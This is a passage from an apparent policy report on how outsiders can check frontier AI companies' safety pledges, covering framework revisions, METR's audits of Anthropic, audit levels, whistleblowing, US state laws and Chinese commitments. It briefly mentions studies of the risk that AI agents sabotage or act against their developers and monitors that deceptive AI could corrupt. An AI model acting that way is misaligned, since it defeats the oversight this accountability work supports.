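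Suppose that Anthropic builds a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case for its safety, while a less careful rival is three months behind. Neither condition holds, so Anthropic has not promised to wait. Yet commercial pressure would be strongest in this situation, and a pause pledge would matter most.

Outsiders would also find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken the new promise. They would need to know what its competitors were about to build and how well those companies had protected it. Anthropic itself warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

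The new version changes less than it appears to, because the earlier one already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, as the table shows. However, that permission was an exception to a general rule, whereas delay is the exception under the new version.

Version 3.0 also added promises that are easier to check. Anthropic committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskier internal ones. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need, Anthropic must show a nearly complete version to an outside reviewer, who may publish criticism of it. Anthropic must also maintain a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it says these are "not hard commitments".

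Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has met or changed. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic recorded this as complete on 6 October 2026. Another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and anyone can check whether it appears. Overall, Anthropic gave up a promise about outcomes and made more promises to publish, which makes its framework easier to verify but less protective.

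### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains the same refusal to commit unilaterally. It was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under the policy, Anthropic's plans at that point include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and published reports on all of this, but not a pause.

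Nearly three weeks later, Anthropic slowed down anyway, delaying its next frontier model by six weeks and saying it might extend the delay in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

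So a company can hold back a model without having promised to. An outsider should welcome the delay but not count it as a kept pledge, because Anthropic would have broken no promise by going ahead, and it alone decides when its progress is good enough to resume.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

All three companies signed the Seoul pause pledge, which makes no exception for what competitors do. Their own frameworks are looser.

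In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI still promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level and adequate safeguards are missing. At the lower High level, OpenAI will not deploy a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The company's leaders decide what is sufficient, and they may accept the risk that remains. The framework also lets OpenAI judge its safeguards against competitors' practices. An earlier version included a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but version 2 does not.

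Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its safety framework. One threshold in version 2.0 referred to AI "substantially accelerating" progress from 2020–2024 rates and gave a doubling as the example. Version 3.0 makes the comparison with "historical rates" and drops the example. It also adds a provision that lets the company justify a deployment by arguing that its model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

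Meta's wording is firmer. The company writes that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. The weakness is the threshold's "uniquely enable" condition.

### Good reasons and moved goalposts

The companies' best argument is that a lone pause may achieve little or even do harm. Anthropic argues in version 3.0 that if one developer stops and others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose some of its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Whether this is right depends on how close the competitors are, how much more careless they are, and whether a public pause would push governments to act, which nobody has good evidence about.

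The argument is a strong objection to an unconditional pause pledge, but it applied equally in September 2023, when Anthropic made one. Anthropic also acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anyone relying on another company's pause pledge should ask whether that company could drop it for the same reason.

Companies can also say that their first thresholds were guesses. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. A year later, Anthropic said it had chosen this threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more, and that the capability, at the level it had set, did not justify those safeguards. In the same review, it admitted that it could not reliably predict how far a model was from a threshold, although its policy had assumed it could. If a company kept a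 threshold it no longer believed in, it would be following its policy without making anyone safer.

Critics reply that a threshold has to hold when a model gets close to it. The reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The timing of version 3.0 gives this charge some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. Anthropic may well have planned the rewrite long before, but an outsider can't tell from the date alone whether a revision was well-founded or just convenient.

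The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's reasons may justify giving up the promise, but the promise is still weaker. A checker should record the loss whatever the reason, because a customer or legislator who relied on the old wording has still lost its protection.

### Telling adaptation from weakening

Signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to publish their reasons when they change their approach, so outsiders have something definite to check each time a company revises its framework:

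1. Save a dated copy of every version, and of other company documents that interpret it.
2. Match the clauses by subject and record whether each change makes the promise stronger, weaker or just different.
3. Look for a published reason that explains the particular change.
4. Find out whether the old clause was about to cost the company something.
5. See whether the company added a promise that does the same job.

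Companies do some of the archiving themselves. Anthropic keeps every version of its policy since 2023 online and usually provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked. It doesn't provide one for version 3.0, the biggest rewrite, so readers have to make that comparison themselves. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy.

Someone who tracks only the framework can miss important facts about it, though. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's securities filing from October and November 2026. The last version removed a statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the research threshold, and added that the company had met that threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

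When comparing clauses, it helps to look for a few substitutions: "will" replaced by "may", a number by an adjective, a named body by an unnamed one, and a fixed limit by a comparison with rivals. Google DeepMind's revision from version 2.0 to version 3.0 contains several. In version 2.0, the company "will" update its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough), but in version 3.0 the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 3.0 also replaces the names of three internal councils that oversaw the process with a reference to an "appropriate governance function".

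Small changes need the same attention. Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" because it amended only a footnote, which listed the attackers that the company's stronger security standard did not have to stop. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. That is a substantial change for a reader worried about an employee stealing model weights.

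A revision can make a threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, the damage needed only to be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model also had to replace a kind of expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. A checker should record both changes rather than call the revision simply "stronger" or "weaker".

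A stated reason helps only if it fits the change. After its evaluations ran three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between them from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed and less thorough testing. Adaptation seems the better description of this change, even though the new promise is weaker and the timing is a little suspicious. The reason is specific, Anthropic disclosed the delay itself, and a delay of only three days suggests that it could have met the old target without much trouble.

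xAI's revision looks much worse. In the draft of February 2025, the company committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. By August, it "may" share material with outside testers and "may" notify law enforcement. It also removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, as Stelling and colleagues point out. xAI can fairly say that the earlier document was only a draft. However, Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, and the thresholds disappeared just after a model had passed them.

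Google DeepMind's case is less clear. The company may have learned that its old thresholds measured the wrong things, and its internal practice may not have changed. But it had agreed in Seoul to publish its reasons. When a company weakens a clause without giving a reason, the fair default is to record a weakening and change the verdict if the company later explains the change. A more generous rule would reward companies for not explaining, and they already have a reason to prefer vague wording now that California can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

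## Getting evidence from inside the company

A company's framework may name the people who must approve a release and the test results they must read first. Only internal records and the people involved can show whether the approvers read those results in time. Outsiders can get this evidence in several ways, and the easiest is to ask for it.

### Asking the company

A survey or press enquiry requires no access, only a company willing to reply. The reply proves little by itself, but it commits the company to a statement that someone else may be able to contradict. Specific questions about dates, names and numbers are therefore more useful. Almost any company can say yes to "Do outside experts test your models?" But if a company is asked when the UK AI Security Institute first received a particular model, the institute also knows the date and may be able to contradict a false answer.

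Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difference. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025, labelled experimental, without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google published it on 16 April. According to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, Google did not mention outside testing in the card. On 28 April it added a reference to external testers but did not name them, then or in its later technical reports.

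That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A spokesperson told TIME that "we're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested the model. Google now named three of the other testers. It also disclosed, as the model card had not, that it gave the institute the model only after the March release.

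The case that Google broke a pledge is stronger on outside testers than on timing. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for reporting on a new model, so Google can argue that a model card published three weeks after the model's release still kept the promise. But the public had the model for those three weeks without a safety report, which defeats much of the point of publishing one. On testers, Seoul signatories agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks, and Google published several reports on the model without doing so.

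Companies can refuse to answer a question or answer a slightly different one. But a false answer has been riskier since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began prohibiting large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. A checker should therefore ask about compliance with a specific clause and get the answer in writing.

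### Testing before release

Outside testers need the model early, and preferably several versions of it, including one without its safeguards. They can then establish whether it has a dangerous ability and how easily a user could bypass its protections. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most testers had the same access as ordinary customers, and any contracts they had were confidential.

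Even a good test provides little evidence of what the company did with the results. A tester may report a dangerous ability and never learn whether the executive who later approved the launch read the report. The company may also change the product after the test by connecting the model to a new tool or relaxing a filter.

Brundage and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call portfolio blindness. Developers run many models at once, and the one they offer for testing may be the best behaved. Another model, used only by staff and with wider permissions, may be riskier. A pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addressed part of this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR could have learned very little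 about this risk from public products alone.

### Checking a company against its own framework

The most direct way to check a promise about process is to send in a reviewer to see whether the company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) explains how this could work. The reviewer doesn't assess the framework itself, so a company with a poor one could pass. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

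The reviewer first turns each promise into controls, which are specific practices that either exist or do not. Controls resemble the indicators that Wang and colleagues used for the White House commitments, but the reviewer can check internal records as well as web pages. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release. Its controls could include two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer picks controls at random and asks for proof. For the quarterly review, the proof might be four dated sets of minutes and an interview with somebody who attended.

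Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence into four tiers:

- Structural: organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers.
- Procedural: internal reports, approval emails and request tickets.
- Operational: staff interviews, meetings the reviewer sits in on, and walkthroughs of a process from start to finish.
- Technical: system logs, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests.

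An organisation chart can show that a safety committee exists, and an approval email can show that it approved a launch. Assessors may need an interview to find out that the members had only an hour to read a 200-page file.

No obvious type of firm can do all of this. The large accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and handle confidential information, but they have limited expertise in frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have that expertise but less experience with compliance reviews and confidential information. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two. They also say a company could review its compliance every twelve months and delay some releases until it has fixed failures in key areas.

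They also describe a minimal version, in which an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence and the company announces that a review took place. This might help the board, but the public would learn almost nothing from it. Anyone who reads that a company has passed an independent review should find out which records the reviewer saw and whether the findings are public.

Reviews can also change the behavior being reviewed, because employees who expect a reviewer to read their messages may censor themselves or move difficult conversations to a channel that leaves no trace. Each reviewer is also another person who could leak or lose a secret. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions such as logging every file the reviewer opens, which seem proportionate, although they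 slow the work down.

### How much an audit can establish

Compliance reviews vary in depth, and readers need to know how deep a given review goes. Brundage, who leads the auditing nonprofit AVERI, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The costs below are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
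| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests through an ordinary software interface, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; deeper access to models, decision records, interviews across teams | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
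| 3 | Several years; full access to models, logs and staff | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Verifying most promises about process requires at least level 2. At level 1, the auditor largely relies on the company's own account of how it works, which is what needs to be verified. At level 2, the auditor can repeat some of the company's tests and check whether it followed its release procedure for a particular model. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

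Even a thorough audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding is valid and to withdraw it when those conditions change. A finding about how the board oversees safety might stay valid for a year, while one about a chatbot's filters might stay valid for a week.

They also propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A company's reasons for keeping security details off its website apply much less to an auditor bound by confidentiality, so refusing the auditor access is stronger evidence of a problem than not publishing the details.

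### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented examples so far are METR's reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used redacted and unredacted drafts to examine the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

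METR has not always agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". When METR published its original and updated reviews in May, it said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

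METR then reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report under quite different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR did make minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

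The other review went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

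They did see the private version of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the research threshold in its framework. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not exactly false, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

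In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it had met the threshold. This doesn't prove that the review forced the admission, but METR had publicly reached a conclusion less comfortable for the company first.

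The public still can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they affected its findings. Without that disclosure, readers could not tell whether METR had little evidence or Anthropic had redacted much of it.

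Access did not remove METR's uncertainty. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. So even people who can see the company's data may be unable to apply a threshold of "twice as fast" with confidence.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it used free computing credits. METR says it is funded by donations, and it has a published conflict-of-interest policy. It still depends on companies for access, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Most future auditors will probably charge the companies they examine.

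Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed with the existing system, in which each plant picked and paid its auditor. For the rest, four things changed:

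1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent staff repeated a sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants responded to the more honest audits by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

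The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not tell which change had the largest effect. Moving the auditor's fee to a neutral fund might achieve little if nobody repeats the measurements. A second engineer can check whether a pollution reading is correct, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. The lesson therefore applies best to narrow facts that another auditor could check in a sample, such as whether a company ran a test on the date it gave or restricted access to its weights. Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy because few firms can audit a frontier developer.

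Brundage and colleagues propose some of the same remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry, and avoid depending on a few clients. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

### Employees who report problems

Employees need no special access to see whether their company is following its own rules. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported complaints from people at OpenAI that the company had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models thoroughly. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had released the model, but not how much time the testers had been given.

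The case also shows why such reports are hard to use. The employees were anonymous, so readers could not judge how much they had seen. Rushed tests may still be adequate, and a member of one team may not know what another team did. A checker should treat such a report as a lead and look for a document or a second witness.

Companies can also make it expensive for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after *Vox* exposed them. Much of a frontier AI employee's wealth may be in company shares, so the threat of losing them can deter criticism more effectively than the threat of dismissal.

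State law now offers whistleblowers some protection. California's law covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing severe risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. In Illinois, large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and summarise reports for directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois employees can also call a hotline run by the state attorney general. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

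Whistleblowing works better alongside an audit. Homewood and colleagues point to evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers. If an employee says that a meeting never took place, for example, an auditor can check by asking for the minutes.

### What state laws add

None of these methods penalises a company for breaking its commitments. The chemical industry's experience is a warning against relying on promises alone. In the late 1980s, after the Bhopal gas disaster, its American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of safe practice. During the period Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied, the programme did not require outside checks and had no explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

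In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared chemical companies that had joined a shared pledge with those that had not, from 1987 to 1996. They used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, and adjusted for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size. Firms that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The study was not an experiment, so it does not prove that joining slowed their improvement. But it does not support the idea that a shared pledge improves behaviour by itself, and it suggests that a pledge can attract companies that need the good publicity.

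Three American states now have laws that attach penalties to AI companies' safety frameworks. All three place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
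| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $3 million per violation |

The New York figures are those given by The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and Particle News reports the Illinois fine.

California's law lets the state enforce safety commitments that developers write themselves. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework, but it decides where to set its thresholds and what to do when a model reaches one. If it fails to comply with its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. Since 2026, skipping a test promised in the framework has been a violation and not just an embarrassment. The attorney general still can't enforce a clause written so loosely that nothing would break it, and other checkers can't test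 compliance with it either.

Even a $3 million fine is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered. The power to investigate may matter more, because an attorney general can demand documents that a journalist or researcher could only request. California also requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction, as far as it safely can. The developer must keep the full text for five years, so the evidence should still exist if an investigation starts late.

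Illinois adds an audit requirement in a law that the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and examines the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also contains rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the auditor's report. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework required by the law must cover the risks of models used only inside the company, so the audit should reach those models too.

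This goes further than any of the voluntary commitments, but it has two weaknesses. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied", in the words of Latham & Watkins, and so can excuse a missed step. The developer also still chooses the auditor, much as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Illinois screens for conflicts of interest, but the Gujarat results suggest that the state should also repeat some of the auditors' checks.

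### Anthropic's promises of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports this waiting period, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot directly observe either the pretraining delay or the waiting period.

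*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed the run "from November to January", mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

To verify this, a checker must know when the run would otherwise have begun. If Anthropic had planned to start on 20 November, a start on 1 January would be exactly six weeks late. If it had planned to start on 30 November, the same start would be only 32 days late, and Anthropic would have broken its promise. The checker must also be able to tell the delayed run from the smaller experiments that Anthropic can continue in the meantime.

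The hard part of the waiting period is deciding what counts. The 14 days might begin when training ends or when an employee first uses the model. Safety researchers might use the model to fix a bug in software they share with the capabilities team. The model could also write training data for its successor without any capabilities researcher using it. Anthropic must also decide which models are new enough to require a wait, since a company could avoid the rule by making many small upgrades.

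These records would settle most of the questions:

| Promise | Record | What it would show | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay | Training schedule from before the decision | The original start date | Managers; an evaluator with access to planning documents |
| Six-week delay | Logs of computing jobs, with their size and purpose | Whether the run began early, perhaps under another name | Technical staff; an evaluator; cloud providers, for total use only |
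| Six-week delay | Security and alignment conditions for starting, with the final approval | Whether Anthropic met the higher standard it set itself | Managers, security staff; an evaluator |
| 14-day wait | Dates on which training ended and staff first used the model | When the wait began | Technical staff; an evaluator |
| 14-day wait | Access permissions and usage logs, by team and project | Whether capabilities researchers used the model | System administrators; an evaluator |
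| 14-day wait | Sources of training data, code changes and automated grading | Whether the model contributed indirectly | Research staff; an evaluator with technical access |
| 14-day wait | Written rules, and a list of exceptions | What Anthropic counted as capabilities research | Managers; the public, if Anthropic published them |

The public can see almost none of this. A launch date would not help much, because Anthropic could start a run on time and release the model late, or start late and catch up. Employees could report a breach, but few would see enough to confirm that both promises had been kept.

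The most promising source of evidence is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Earlier in the autumn, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and he says it has begun to do so. METR has already examined data on computing power and AI use there, which is close to what these checks require. But its eleven weeks there ended on 29 October, before the delay was due to finish and before Anthropic announced the waiting period. For these checks, an evaluator would have to be there in January, with permission to read the logs and publish a yes-or-no answer.

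An evaluator with time to check only one promise should probably check the waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it as AI progress accelerated. Both figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The waiting period also applies to every new frontier model, so Anthropic will have many more chances to break it.

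In September, after an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The November promises are only partly predictable. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and neither promise is in its safety framework. If Anthropic quietly dropped the wait, California could not fine it for breaking the framework. A false public statement about the wait might still cause legal trouble, including with investors, now that Anthropic is a listed company. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day rule into the framework and defined when the wait begins and what research it covers, an auditor could test it and a state could enforce it.

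## What Chinese companies have promised and disclosed

Most of China's leading AI developers have made their safety pledges through a domestic industry alliance that a state research institute helps to run. Only three of them, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, have also signed the Seoul commitments. The domestic pledges include much of the same content, but no pledge to pause and no duty to publish a safety framework. Most Chinese companies therefore have to be judged against the domestic pledges rather than the Seoul commitments.

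### From Seoul to Shanghai

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the AI safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the commitments had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and that the low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

That December, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published its own text, which 17 companies had signed. Under the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies promise to:

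1. Set up a safety team with a designated leader, and manage risks throughout a system's life.
2. Have experts test models before the company releases or updates them.
3. Protect training data against tampering and users' data against leaks.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, test them for weaknesses, and prepare for incidents.
5. Disclose their safety measures and their models' abilities, limits and risks.
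6. Do research on frontier safety and share the findings.

The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and the state-owned operator China Mobile. The English copy in the AGORA archive lists some others under unfamiliar names. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu, 01.AI as "Zero One Everything", and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Someone who searched that copy for "DeepSeek" would wrongly conclude that the company had not signed.

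The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that is the country's counterpart to an AI safety institute, hosted the launch of a revised text on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), or China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, has seven points. The first five did not change, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In the new seventh point, companies promise to take part in international discussions on AI safety, share what they learn about managing risks, and help educate the public about AI.

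In the sixth point of the 2024 version, companies promised to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents and robots. The 2025 version drops all of this, including the framework's only reference to systems that people cannot control. Companies now promise to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios", which the framework does not define. At the launch event, Yu Xiaohui, who heads the state research institute behind the pledges, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The drafters may have meant "high-risk scenarios" to include those dangers, but a company could read the term much more narrowly.

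### No thresholds and no pause

| | Seoul (May 2024) | AIIA (December 2024) | Framework (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by February 2025 | No such promise | No such promise |
| Danger thresholds | Set them, explain the choice, give examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Same |
| Pause pledge | Yes, "in the extreme" | None | None |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment | Test models before release or update | Same |
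| Open-source models | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" | Same |
| Frontier risks | Severe risks from the most capable models | Bias, discrimination, "uncontrollable elements" | Misuse in "high-risk scenarios" |

A risk baseline could be equivalent to a threshold, but the company does not have to publish it or explain how it chose it, and the text specifies no consequence for exceeding it. A company that found a new model exceeded its baseline could raise the baseline and launch the model without outsiders knowing.

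Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wants AI to strengthen the economy and is trying to show that its earlier crackdown on technology companies is over. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference about why the drafters left red lines out.

They knew of the idea. CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The day its framework came out, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released a separate one, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. However, the laboratory's framework is voluntary guidance for developers.

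Another sign of the gap is *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a study of AI safety governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which Yu heads. The study advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI as an example of a company that has done so. Its Alibaba example instead concerns compliance on personal data, content, model security and intellectual property.

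The Chinese commitments are stronger than their Western counterparts in some respects. The companies promise to test every release and update, while the White House commitments apply only to models more powerful than the company's current best. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, though, if a company updated a model without testing it. The Chinese sections on data and infrastructure are also more detailed, with specific promises on encryption, access controls and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system.

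### What changes between Chinese and English

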